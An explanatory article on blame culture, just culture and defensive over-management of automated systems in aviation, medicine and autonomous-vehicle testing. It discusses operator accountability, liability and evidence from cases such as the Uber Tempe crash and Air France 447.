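# Blame culture and defensive over-management of AI systems in safety-critical operations

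## What blame culture and defensive over-management mean

Automated systems now do much of the moment-to-moment work of flying aircraft, reading medical scans and running industrial plants, and they also drive cars on some roads. In most of these settings, a person still watches the system and can step in. That person often has to answer for it when something goes wrong, and knows this while working. Psychologists, lawyers and safety specialists disagree about how this knowledge affects safety.

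An air traffic controller works with software that recommends instructions for aircraft. The recommendations have been good for months, but one afternoon one looks wrong to her, and she has perhaps a minute to follow it or overrule it. *Staying on Top of Automation* (Daeunert, 2024), written after a career as a controller and as safety manager of Frankfurt Tower, presents an invented case much like this one. In that case, if the operator follows the recommendation and it ends badly, the managers ask why someone with such expensive training failed to spot the error. If the operator refuses it and that ends badly, they ask why anyone would ignore a system they had installed to help. If the operator refuses it and turns out to be right, the reward is a pat on the shoulder. Each time, the managers judge the choice by its outcome, which the operator could not know when making it.

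### Accountability, blame and liability

An operator is a person who supervises or uses an automated system and can intervene in it. The controller is an operator, and so are pilots, radiologists who use diagnostic software, and safety drivers, who sit behind the wheel of self-driving cars during testing.

Accountability is the expectation that a person will explain their conduct to others, whether or not punishment follows. Blame is the judgement that the person did wrong and deserves reproach or worse for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or, in criminal law, to be punished for it. One can apply without the others, though people use the three words almost interchangeably after an accident.

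Suppose the controller follows the recommendation, two aircraft come far too close, and a passenger breaks an arm when one crew swerves. In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) obliges her to report the event within 72 hours, so she is accountable. Her employer may not penalise her on the basis of what she reports unless she acted wilfully or showed a severe disregard of an obvious risk, and the reporting system is explicitly not meant to attribute "blame or liability". The injured passenger can still sue, because the regulation leaves civil claims by third parties to national law, and national criminal law still applies. Somebody may therefore have to pay damages even though the employer found no fault with the controller. Her colleagues may also blame her informally, without any report, hearing or lawsuit.

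### Blame culture, just culture and "no blame"

An organisation or sector has a blame culture when it responds to failures by finding and punishing an individual. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018), a survey of managers in a German public administration, describes this as a "negative error culture". Errors are not supposed to happen in such a culture, so people hide them, and when hiding fails, someone gets the blame. The causes remain, so the errors continue.

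A no-blame policy exempts every unsafe act from punishment. The idea became popular in the 1990s as a reaction to punitive workplaces, but the psychologist James Reason considered it "neither feasible nor desirable". In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) argued that a few unsafe acts are egregious, such as reckless rule-breaking and substance abuse. Colleagues usually know who the habitual offenders are, and are also the people most likely to get hurt. Seeing the offenders go unpunished every day weakens these colleagues' trust in management.

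Reason's alternative was a just culture, which does not punish honest errors but still punishes gross negligence and deliberate violations. European aviation law has since adopted the idea. Its definition protects people's actions, omissions and decisions that are "commensurate with their experience and training", but not gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Unlike a no-blame policy, a just culture requires someone to judge which acts are culpable. In his foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the international aviation safety network GAIN, Reason reported "general indications" that aviation organisations judge only about 10 per cent of the actions contributing to bad events culpable. This was an impression, for which he gave no data there. If it is roughly right, the two policies differ in how they treat only about one in ten of these actions.

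Sorting blameworthy acts from blameless ones is hard because people can break the same rule for different reasons. Reason, building on scenarios from the safety consultant David Marx, describes three technicians who inspect an aircraft's fuselage at night and miss a dangerous crack. The first uses a work stand and bright lights, as airline policy requires. The second walks underneath with a flashlight because that is less trouble. The third also uses a flashlight from below, but the stand is broken, there are no strong lights, the shift is short-staffed and the aircraft is about to leave. Although the second and third technicians both broke the rules, Reason faults only the second individually and holds the company responsible in the third case, where the equipment was broken.

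For such cases he recommends a "substitution test", taken from the airline captain Neil Johnston. The test is to imagine someone with comparable qualifications and experience in the person's place, facing events as they looked at the time. If the substitute would probably have done the same, blame serves no purpose.

In *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence*, Baumgartner and Malakis (2023), both working controllers, imagine a colleague who gets a "peculiar suggestion" from a digital assistant whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Controllers received no formal training in machine learning at the time, so it is unclear which response would be commensurate with their training. Baumgartner and Malakis think it would be hard to blame an untrained controller for much at all, and that the burden moves to the organisation. Under the *European Just Culture Declaration*, a set of principles for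 aviation organisations, organisations should assess individuals by their experience and training and "not on the outcome of an event". The managers in Daeunert's story judge by the outcome instead.

Dekker (2009), in *Just culture*, connects the insistence on a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct with the sociology of Émile Durkheim, in which trials and disciplinary hearings show the members of a group where that line is. On that reading, punishment serves a purpose for the organisation other than preventing the next accident, so evidence about accidents alone will not persuade people to give it up.

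### Relying too much and relying too little

Blame is only one reason people handle automation badly, and researchers had described the others well before the current generation of AI. The standard terms come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). It defines "use" as an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off, "misuse" as overreliance on automation, and "disuse" as neglecting or underusing it. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how people will perform afterwards, leaving operators with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

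Misuse often takes the form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the system gave no warning. Their driving examples include the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, died in the collision. In an error of commission, a person acts wrongly because of the system's output. In the British Post Office scandal, for example, a faulty accounting system (with no AI in it) showed money missing, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted because people preferred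 to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the software was faulty.

Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of those to designers who forget how rare the danger is. Suppose a dangerous condition is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and a detector catches 99 per cent of the real cases while raising a false alarm in only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In 100,000 checks, it would catch 99 of the 100 real dangers but also raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. In air traffic control, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes how frequent false warnings of aircraft conflicts could produce a "cry wolf" effect, after which controllers disregard alerts. This explanation doesn't involve blame, since the controllers ignore alerts because they have stopped believing them.

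### A test for defensive over-management

Defensive over-management means intervening in, overriding or double-checking a system more than safety warrants, in order to avoid blame. Its counterpart, defensive deference, means following a system against one's own judgement because disagreeing with it carries more blame. Daeunert's operator could do either, depending on which kind of blame the operator fears more.

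We can tell defensive interventions from prudent ones by asking whether the operator would still intervene if nobody could blame them. The test assumes that the danger, the operator's knowledge and the downsides of intervening stay the same, and that only the prospect of reproach, discipline or a lawsuit disappears. It is close to Artinger and colleagues' definition of a defensive decision, in which a person believes one option is best for the organisation or client but knowingly picks a second-best option to protect themselves. They rightly distinguish this from risk aversion. An investment manager who thinks a share is overpriced but buys it because everyone else is buying takes on more risk for the firm and less for himself.

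Suppose a safety driver's car approaches a cyclist and has not yet slowed, and she takes over early. If she has a second to decide and cannot tell whether the car will brake, the takeover is prudent, and she would do the same with no one watching. If she has seen the car handle this situation many times and fully expects it to do so again, but takes over because she pictures an investigator asking why she sat still, the takeover is defensive. It also keeps the engineers from learning what the car would have done. If her employer has told her to take over at the first doubt, she is doing her job, and any defensiveness is on the part of whoever wrote the instruction.

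A radiologist agrees with diagnostic software that a scan is clear, then orders another scan. If a faint shadow bothers her, or the patient's history makes a missed tumour more likely than the software's output suggests, she would want the second scan even with no risk of a lawsuit. But if she expects it to show nothing and change nothing in the patient's care, and wants it on file in case of a complaint, the scan is defensive. The patient has to wait and worry, and some kinds of scan also involve radiation.

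An operator in a control room overrides the automatic regulation of a pressure valve and controls it by hand. If a sensor has been drifting all week, the override is justified regardless of what managers think. If the operator trusts the automatic control but remembers a colleague being reprimanded for "just watching", the override is defensive. If the operator distrusts the controller because of old false alarms and would override it even when no one was watching, the override is an example of disuse. Disuse may be just as bad for the plant, but better alarms might fix it, while a gentler disciplinary policy would not.

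The test identifies only a motive, and a bad motive can produce a good decision. A lazy operator might make a necessary check only for fear of a reprimand, which is why the definition also requires that the intervention exceed what safety warrants. Motives also mix, and operators may not know their own. Prudent and defensive takeovers look the same from the outside, so researchers cannot separate them using a log of interventions. They have to vary the threat of blame while holding the danger constant, or ask people in confidence. Artinger and colleagues asked 950 managers, who said that on average 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. This shows that people will admit to defensive decisions, though these managers were administrators, not machine operators.

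*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers one reason why an operator's motive matters even if the valve ends up in the same position. It argues that a person oversees a system effectively only with enough causal power over it, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and "fitting intentions", which means wanting to reduce the risk. A defensive operator can have the first three and still be aiming for self-protection instead. Such an operator will reduce risk only as long as the safe action also happens to be the self-protective one.

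"Defensive over-management" is a description, not an established technical term, so evidence on it has to come from related fields. Human-factors research on disuse covers the same behaviour with a different cause. Defensive medicine, meaning tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to avoid blame or litigation, has the same cause but usually involves no automated system. Management research on defensive decisions is broader than either. *Defensive decision making* (2021) presents a scale for measuring such decisions with two related dimensions, "avoidance" and "approach", which suggests that self-protection does not always mean holding back. Precautionary takeovers in vehicle testing, where a safety driver takes control before any danger is apparent, are the closest in setting, but the term does not specify the driver's motive.

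### Three positions and four disputed questions

Some writers argue that blame damages safety because operators who fear it hide their errors and work to protect themselves. Others reply that operators must remain accountable, since people who never have to explain their decisions have less reason to make them carefully. Still others object that operators get blamed for things they could not control, which Madeleine Clare Elish called the "moral crumple zone".

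Much of the disagreement is over four unsettled questions of fact. The first is whom jurors and the public blame when a person and a machine share a task, and whether overruling the machine attracts more blame than following it. The second is whom courts and statutes hold liable when an autonomous system fails. The third is whether fear of blame makes operators intervene too much, defer too much, or do neither to any great extent. The fourth is whether punishment reduces incident reporting, which organisations need in order to learn from their near misses.

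## The argument that blame makes automated operations less safe

The case against blame comes mostly from people who study accidents. Reason and Marx developed it in aviation and medicine, as did Sidney Dekker, who wrote on just culture while at Lund University's aviation school. Carl Macrae, who studies risk in organisations, has since applied it to autonomous systems. The argument has four premises: most failures have causes beyond the last person to act; knowing the outcome makes that person's error look obvious; punishment cannot deter an honest error; and people who fear punishment protect themselves in ways that reduce safety and deprive the organisation of information. Some are much better supported than others.

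### Causes beyond the last person to act

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, who was alone in the car, had looked away from the road 23 times in the previous three minutes, and records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reviewed 48 public documents on the crash and found many other contributing factors, which a search for a culprit could have missed.

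The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and each change erased the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Engineers had programmed it to then wait one second in case of a false alarm, so the operator heard a warning only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency brakes during automated driving, which would probably have prevented the death. Five months earlier, the company had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it did not routinely check whether that operator was paying attention. Macrae calls this reliance on the operator a "vigilance dependency", because the design is safe only if a person watches for hours without a lapse.

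No one can act on a warning of 0.2 seconds. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) estimates that an operator may need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. Johnsen and Park therefore treat "human error" as the starting point of an investigation.

None of this makes the Uber operator blameless. The system was badly designed, but watching television at the wheel was hardly an honest slip. The premise is about preventing future accidents, and punishing her would have left the one-second delay and the disabled brakes in other cars. Macrae's evidence is uneven. The timings come from federal investigators, but much of what he reports about Uber's management comes from journalists' company sources. He calls his framework provisional.

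### Why the error looks obvious afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once the outcome is known, how foreseeable it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew. Both make investigators judge an operator more harshly when the system keeps a log, because they can replay the few seconds in which a takeover would have saved a life and see the danger plainly. They rarely replay the many uneventful trips. Uber's cars, for example, had driven the Tempe test circuit about 50,000 times.

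Outcome bias can become official policy. Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, describes a Texas hospital that gave nurses points for each medication error. It assigned 1 to 5 points for the type of error, 2 to 6 for the method of giving the drug, and 1 to 6 for the class of drug. It then added 5 points if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. A total above 55 could get the nurse fired for "gross negligence". The worst possible error therefore scored 22 points and led to a written warning if the patient was unharmed, while the most trivial error scored 74 if the patient died.

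Marx accepts that courts punish a drunk driver more severely for killing someone than for hitting a fence, because the driver chose to drive drunk. He objects to punishing a nurse according to the consequences of a slip, which the nurse cannot choose. Judging by outcome also lets reckless people go unpunished. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he describes a hospital culture of "no harm, no foul", in which managers ignore dangerous habits until a patient gets hurt.

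### What punishment can deter

Marx thinks punishment works on people who consciously disregard a risk but has little or no effect on people who never meant to make a mistake. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, adds that delayed punishment generally fails to improve behaviour and breeds resentment, even among colleagues who might be next. Discipline that follows an accident investigation is nearly always delayed.

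Many people in the same industries disagree. In 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed, killing 110 people, after mechanics loaded its hold with oxygen generators that lacked safety caps. The editor of *Aviation Week* wrote that prosecutors were right to bring charges, because workers need some fear of prosecution. Dekker answers that such threats discourage people from reporting errors without preventing the errors themselves.

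That reply overlooks the choices people make before an error. Marx himself quotes the argument, from the commentary to the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal law, that the threat of punishment gives careless people "an additional motive to take care before acting". Nobody decides to misread a display, but people do decide whether to sleep before a shift and whether to put the phone away. A threat won't keep an operator's attention from drifting after an hour of watching nothing happen, but it might well stop her from streaming a show.

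Marx answers that an organisation benefits more from what it learns through honest reports than from the care people take out of fear. He cites "tremendous reductions" in harm in aviation and in industrial injury programmes but gives no figures. Those programmes also rewarded safe behaviour, so milder discipline may not account for all of the improvement. The third premise holds for slips and lapses but is doubtful for choices, and Marx and Reason both allow punishment for the worst choices.

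### How self-protection damages an automated operation

In one of Marx's scenarios, a hospital worker draws blood from a patient who dislikes the lights, so she turns them off and, against the rules, labels the tubes at the nurses' station. There she picks up a stray tube of someone else's blood and labels that too. The hospital can fix the problem only if she admits where she labelled the tubes. Marx suspects that if admitting this brings discipline, she will say she followed the procedure and has no idea what went wrong. He also reprints an American airline's policy under which employees who reported their own misjudgement within ten minutes still lost five days' pay.

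People protecting themselves from blame can also destroy evidence directly. After a 1995 airliner crash in New Zealand killed four people, accident investigators gave the cockpit voice recording to prosecutors, who were pursuing the pilots for manslaughter. Other pilots sued to stop police from obtaining such recordings and lost. Dekker recounts that pilots soon began disabling the recorders on their own flights, until the law changed.

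In an automated operation, self-protection would first add to the operator's workload, because she would be rehearsing her defence while watching the system. Dekker, citing a review of experiments on accountability, argues that anxiety about being held to account takes attention away from the main task. In SKYbrary's *Just Culture Manifesto*, the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL similarly claims that unfair blame "adversely affects healthy judgements about risks".

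Needless overrides also create chances for manual error, because a person who has only been watching must suddenly act. In October 2018 a Waymo test car was driving itself at about 21 miles per hour in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began to move into its lane. Waymo's collision report (2018) states that the test driver took manual control "out of an abundance of caution" and began changing lanes to the right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 miles per hour had just entered that lane to overtake. The two vehicles collided, injuring the motorcyclist. According to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the driver had not seen the motorcycle.

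After every takeover, Waymo simulates what its software would have done, and it concluded that the software would have avoided this collision. *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) commented, "Of course it would have". The sarcasm is fair, since the company had an interest in the result. The published accounts don't suggest that the driver feared blame, but the crash illustrates the harm an override can do, whatever the motive.

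Overriding a good system gives up its benefit even when no crash results. Suppose the software handles 999 of every 1,000 merging cars safely and a hurried person handles 995. An operator who takes over every time raises the number of failures from one to five. Intervening improves safety only if she can tell in advance which case the software will get wrong, and fear of blame doesn't help her do that.

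Early takeovers also spoil test data, because they end the test before the engineers see the result. Simulation can recover some of the lost information, but the other road users in a simulation do only what the engineers' model predicts. Uber's cars reportedly needed an intervention every one to three miles in the weeks before the Tempe crash, and a figure like that combines takeovers caused by software faults with those caused by operators' caution. Each takeover also needs review, so a large number of defensive ones would worsen delays like the "learning lag" Macrae describes at Uber, where near misses, including a test car that drove onto the pavement, reportedly went unexamined for days.

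Blame also makes written records less complete. An operator who expects a lawyer to read her report has reason to write that she followed procedure and to leave out her hesitation and the confusing display, the details a designer most needs. Inspectors have a similar motive because, as Dekker points out, a prosecutor can turn a list of "violations" in a safety inspection into criminal charges.

These harms are plausible, but most are inferences. Dekker's example of defensive practice comes from medicine, and neither he nor Reason, Marx or Macrae measures how often fear of blame makes operators override an automated system.

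### How just culture draws its line

In 1978 the English judge Lord Denning ruled that in some highly skilled jobs a single lapse is enough to justify dismissal. James Reason replied that everyone makes errors, so under this rule employers would eventually have to dismiss every pilot and control-room operator. He still wanted to distinguish culpable unsafe acts from blameless ones, and proposed a decision tree for doing so.

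An investigator using the tree takes each unsafe act separately and asks whether the person intended the harm, had taken drugs or alcohol, or knowingly broke a safety procedure. If they knowingly broke one, the investigator asks whether it was available, workable, intelligible and correct. The investigator then applies the substitution test by considering whether a comparable colleague would probably have done the same. Reason suggests asking a "jury" of the person's peers whether they could be sure they would have acted differently.

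A person who fails the test is not necessarily to blame. A technician's faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London, and Reason accepts that a properly trained colleague would have done the work differently. But Reason considers the technician mostly blameless because he had largely taught himself, with inadequate training and supervision.

Marx sorts conduct by the risk a person chose to take. Human error is inadvertent. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut the person has come to see as acceptable, and managers should respond with coaching. Reckless behaviour is a conscious choice to endanger others and deserves punishment even if no one gets hurt.

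The Waymo driver makes a good test case if the company's simulation is right and he overrode a system that was about to do the correct thing. Nothing published suggests that he meant harm, had taken drugs or alcohol, or broke a rule, and taking over was part of his job. The peers must judge him by what he could perceive, so they cannot use the simulation. He saw a car coming into his lane, and Digital Trends quoted Waymo's chief executive as saying that he reacted to "what he thought would be a collision". Most test drivers would probably have taken over too, so the override passes the test. The lane change is a separate act and harder to judge, because some peers might insist that they would have checked the right-hand lane first, while others might admit that they could not be sure of doing so with a car closing in from the left.

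The substitution test cannot distinguish a defensive override from a prudent one when the whole workforce overrides defensively. If every driver in a company takes over at the slightest excuse because managers punish hesitation, a comparable colleague would have done the same, so each driver passes. Reason could accept that result, since a habit shared by the whole workforce points to a fault in the organisation.

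It is also unclear who counts as a comparable colleague when the system is new. A veteran driver new to the software would probably distrust it and take over early, while a driver with hundreds of hours in the car might have learned to wait or grown complacent. The Uber operator had 152 hours in automated mode, so she at least had peers. But Uber could put new software on public roads without a fixed set of track tests, so even a colleague who had driven the car the previous month might have known it to behave differently.

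Investigators using the *Decision making chart*, the version of the tree from the Finnish transport regulator Traficom, look for shortcomings in training or experience "compared to the peer group". With a new system, there may be no peer group. Clapham Junction is the better precedent: if nobody has received adequate training on a system, the organisation that put it into service should answer for most of the resulting errors.

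### Who draws the line

Dekker has a more basic objection than the difficulty of finding suitable peers. He argues that culpability is a judgment people make about an act, not a property of the act that an investigator can discover. Someone has to decide what counts as "reasonable" care or a "deficiency" in training, and even calling an act a "violation" assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong. For Dekker, the important question is therefore who gets to decide which acts are culpable. An earlier European directive, for example, told states not to prosecute people who reported incidents, except for gross negligence, but left each state's courts to decide what gross negligence was.

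Marx's experience in hospitals supports his argument. His firm asked hospital staff about a nurse and a doctor who had both neglected to wash their hands. It found "radically different views" of how the nurse and the doctor, who had more power, should each answer for the same lapse.

Automation can widen this gap because the employer often controls both the evidence and the discipline. Uber chose the one-second delay, the disabled brakes and the single operator, and its operators had no authority to halt testing when they saw a danger. Waymo ran the simulation that showed its driver had made the wrong choice, and the driver had no simulation of his own to challenge it.

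Dekker would settle in advance who will judge, and would include practitioners who know the work. He would send incident reports to a safety department outside the operator's chain of command and abolish suspensions and financial penalties after incidents. For judgments made outside the organisation, he considers judges who screen prosecutions, specialist prosecutors inside the regulator, and professional disciplinary boards. He admits that a regulator might pursue an operator to hide its own poor oversight, and that a profession might sacrifice a member to keep outsiders away. Macrae would separate learning from blame further, using investigators who work only on learning from failures and have no part in assigning blame or liability.

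Dekker wants to hold operators accountable by having them explain what happened and help change the system. He thinks they will do this more willingly if what they say cannot be used to convict them. This is persuasive for the Waymo driver, whose account of those few seconds could improve both training and software. It is less persuasive for an operator who was streaming a television show. Fairer judges would still have to decide whether she should keep her job, and Dekker discusses who should judge an operator's conduct without giving them a standard for doing so.

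## The argument for keeping operators answerable

Most people who want operators to stay answerable accept much of the case against blame. Dutch aviation prosecutors, for instance, do not want to punish honest mistakes. But they object to letting only engineers and safety departments judge an operator's conduct, and so do many relatives of crash victims, the boards that license American doctors, and some psychologists who study accountability. Their side argues that a personal stake keeps operators attentive, and that people shielded from consequences take more risks. Evidence could refute both predictions. Their side also argues that somebody owes victims an answer, and that authority over a machine brings responsibility for using it. Those claims are mainly about what blame is for, and accident statistics cannot settle them.

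### Attention to a machine that rarely fails

Watching a reliable system is dull, and people get worse at it the longer they do it. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call this decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though researchers still dispute its cause after more than 75 years. If attention is a resource that runs out, the threat of being held to account won't restore it. But if attention wanders because little seems to depend on the next minute, an operator who must answer for a missed warning has a reason to keep watching.

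Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) tested these explanations on 36 young adults in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*. The participants watched photographs that faded from one to the next every 0.8 seconds, and pressed a key for each city but not for the occasional mountain. Everyone started with $18. In one version, each wrong press cost 25 cents. In the other, they could lose the whole $18 on a single marked mountain, without knowing when it would appear. Both stakes made people more accurate overall than unpaid participants in an earlier experiment. Accuracy still fell over the ten minutes with the small losses, but it fell less with the single large one, particularly among people who did that version second.

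An accident is more like the single large loss, so the result gives the argument some support. But these participants expected the marked mountain within minutes, while a safety driver may go months without an emergency. Macrae's objection to designs that depend on unbroken vigilance also still applies, because even a stake that reduces lapses leaves some. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe newer studies in which interest in the task, as well as motivation, slowed the decline in vigilance, so a better-designed job might achieve part of what defenders of blame expect from it. A ten-minute experiment with money cannot show whether fear of discipline adds anything during a full shift.

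### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the consequences. A driver whose insurance covers every scratch has less reason to park carefully, so insurers make drivers pay the first part of each claim. On this argument, holding operators personally accountable gives them a similar reason to take care.

In *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Morris, Maddalon and Miner describe how people who have seen a machine behave well start to treat it as insurance. In their reading, the Uber operator in Tempe watched television because she had shifted the risk to a car that seemed to be driving well, not because she valued television above human life. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) similarly finds that other motorists take less care when self-driving cars drive more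 carefully, but this result comes from a game-theoretic model that assumes drivers are self-interested.

Morris and colleagues call their paper speculative, and it gives little support to blaming operators. They think people are "wholly unprepared" to detect untrustworthy machines and that telling them to do so doesn't help. They also describe a second moral hazard, in which an owner puts a system into service without accepting full responsibility for its failures. If the operator takes the blame, the company is protected from the consequences of those failures, much as insurance would protect it.

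Some evidence from medicine suggests that liability makes people careful. Between 2003 and 2005, five American states capped the damages that malpractice victims could win for non-economic losses such as pain. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared these states with others that had not changed their rules. They found that hospital patients were generally less safe after the caps, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law's ability*. The researcher Jack Needleman, quoted by Medical Xpress (2022), put the increase in preventable adverse events at 16 per cent.

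Other studies reached different conclusions. *Medical errors, medical negligence and defensive medicine* cites a review in which many studies found no significant link between higher liability risk and better care. For road accidents, a review in Jotwell counts nearly a dozen attempts to measure deterrence, with mixed results. Weaker liability may help some patients while harming others. *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability* compared surgery for shoulder fractures across American states. Where malpractice pressure was lower, each percentage-point increase in the share of patients who had surgery was associated with a 0.32-point increase in successful treatment and a 0.21-point increase in deaths.

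Even if the caps did make hospitals less safe, individual doctors may not be the reason. Doctors' fear of lawsuits varies little with the law in their state. *Defensive Medicine* reports that 68 per cent of physicians in the five states with the highest malpractice risk said they practised defensively, compared with 64 per cent in the five with the lowest. Caps also reduce what hospitals stand to lose, so the hospitals themselves may have taken less care. That would be a reason to hold organisations liable, which few systems-safety writers would oppose.

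### Answering for the decision or for the result

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and later researchers distinguish between accountability for the process of a decision and for its outcome. Under process accountability, an air traffic controller who gets an odd recommendation from her software has to explain what she saw, what she checked and why she chose as she did. Under outcome accountability, her managers ask only whether the aircraft stayed apart.

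Earlier experiments mostly favoured holding people accountable for their process rather than for outcomes. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) lists findings that people who answer for outcomes stick with failing investments, think less carefully and pay less attention. A defender of accountability can therefore agree with Marx that the Texas hospital was wrong to punish nurses according to whether the patient died, and still expect a nurse to explain how she came to pick up the wrong drug.

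In Chang and colleagues' own experiment, forecasts were most accurate when people were judged on outcomes. For ten months, 1,850 volunteers forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. Some were judged on accuracy, some on the quality of their reasoning and some on both. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), the pooled forecasts of people judged on accuracy averaged 0.28, against 0.30 for those judged on both and 0.33 for those judged on reasoning. However, the people judged on reasoning wrote explanations that were more useful to other forecasters, which matters to an organisation trying to learn from its operators.

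*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis of nine experiments, found no overall difference in performance between people held accountable for outcomes and those held accountable for process. Process accountability worked better for simple tasks and outcome accountability for complex ones. The results varied widely, though, and the complexity ratings are open to question because the raters gave inventing new products the lowest possible score.

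None of this justifies judging an operator by one accident. Under Chang and colleagues' scoring, a forecaster who gives an event a 75 per cent chance scores 0.125 if it happens and 1.125 if it does not, so the score on a single question depends heavily on luck. Across a hundred questions, the luck largely evens out. A company could fairly compare operators on hundreds of routine decisions, but not on the single case examined at a disciplinary hearing after a crash.

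Process accountability also has a drawback. Chang and colleagues note that people held accountable for their process tend to fall back on standard practice, because they can then claim to have done all they could. A radiologist might order a needless second scan and carefully document it. Experiments on automation bias test this kind of effect more directly than forecasting studies do.

### What victims want

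In June 2009, ice probably blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disengaged, and the crew failed to correct the stall that followed. All 228 people aboard died, so the pilots could not be prosecuted. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter and fined them the maximum of €225,000 each, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

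Daniele Lamy, who heads a French victims' association, and Nelson Faria Marinho, who heads a Brazilian one, both lost sons. Lamy welcomed the verdict, but Marinho was not satisfied. Newsday (2026) reported that he wanted prison sentences for the people who ran the companies at the time. He differs from the systems-safety writers on the purpose of blame. He was asking for more than prevention, so better sensors and training would not meet his demand.

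But his demand doesn't require blaming operators. Marinho wanted executives punished. The presiding judge criticised the lower court for ignoring the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", as quoted in The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. Prosecutors also don't always share the victims' view. Airbus (2026) pointed out that the conviction contradicted earlier submissions by the public prosecutor's office, although prosecutors later appealed against the companies' acquittal.

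Victims can also get an answer without the offender being sentenced. *Reconciling Criminal Law Enforcement with Just Culture* (Van Bijsterveldt and Verhaegh, 2023) describes a Dutch private pilot whose grossly negligent flyby nearly caused a collision. He had shown no concern for the other pilot, who was badly shaken. Van Bijsterveldt and Verhaegh, who handle aviation cases for the Dutch prosecution service, urged the two pilots to talk, then dropped the case on condition that the offender share the lessons with his flying club. The victim considered the matter settled "among pilots". *Just Culture Done to You or with You?* (Couteaux and Smoker, 2023) traces the approach to restorative justice. The approach is close to the accountability Dekker wants, except that the offender knew he could still be fined.

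### Why prosecutors want to decide for themselves

In *Justice and safety*, Fred Bijlsma, then the Dutch national aviation prosecutor, argued that only a prosecutor, and ultimately a court, can decide whether a mistake amounted to gross negligence. He argued that a chief pilot or control-room supervisor cannot make that decision, because nobody in a civilised country can claim immunity from criminal law. Dutch prosecutors may drop a case in the general interest, but the person who reported the offence can ask a court to order a prosecution.

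The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* gives a more practical reason. Astrid Nienhuis, an earlier aviation prosecutor, thought it necessary to prosecute three air traffic control staff over a 1998 near-collision at Schiphol, as their organisation was trying to keep the police and the courts out. The organisation replied that it should have been the defendant because it had trained the staff and built the system.

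The Dutch Public Prosecution Service now uses its power to prosecute sparingly. Under its *Instruction on the investigation and prosecution of civil aviation occurrences* (2020), it prosecutes in principle only when intent or gross negligence led to an accident, a serious danger or repeated violations. A separate government bureau receives incident reports and forwards to prosecutors only those that suggest intent or gross negligence. Prosecutors can use these reports to guide an investigation, but not as evidence against the people who wrote them. Van Bijsterveldt and Verhaegh's charts show ten case outcomes in major commercial aviation from 2020 to 2022, mostly involving alcohol, and 46 in general aviation, which includes private flying.

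One of their cases shows what can happen when prosecutors do not receive a report. A 77-year-old pilot took off from a taxiway with two passengers and barely cleared an aircraft with 11 people on board. The bureau saw no gross negligence and did not forward the report, and the aviation authority saw no way to intervene. More than a year later, a second report about the same pilot reached the prosecutors. He handed in his licence at the end of their investigation.

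Dekker would reply that outsiders don't know the work well enough to judge it. The Dutch partly accept this, since prosecutors discuss borderline cases with people from the industry. According to Bijlsma, three cases had reached prosecutors through such discussions by the end of 2012, and they investigated all three and prosecuted none. Less reassuringly, prosecutors hold it against suspects if they fail to "take responsibility". One pilot told an airport manager to call the police if the manager had a problem with his flying, and prosecutors sought a suspended flying ban on top of a fine because of this attitude. The court imposed a larger fine, half of it suspended, but no ban. This policy puts suspects at a disadvantage if they use their right to remain silent.

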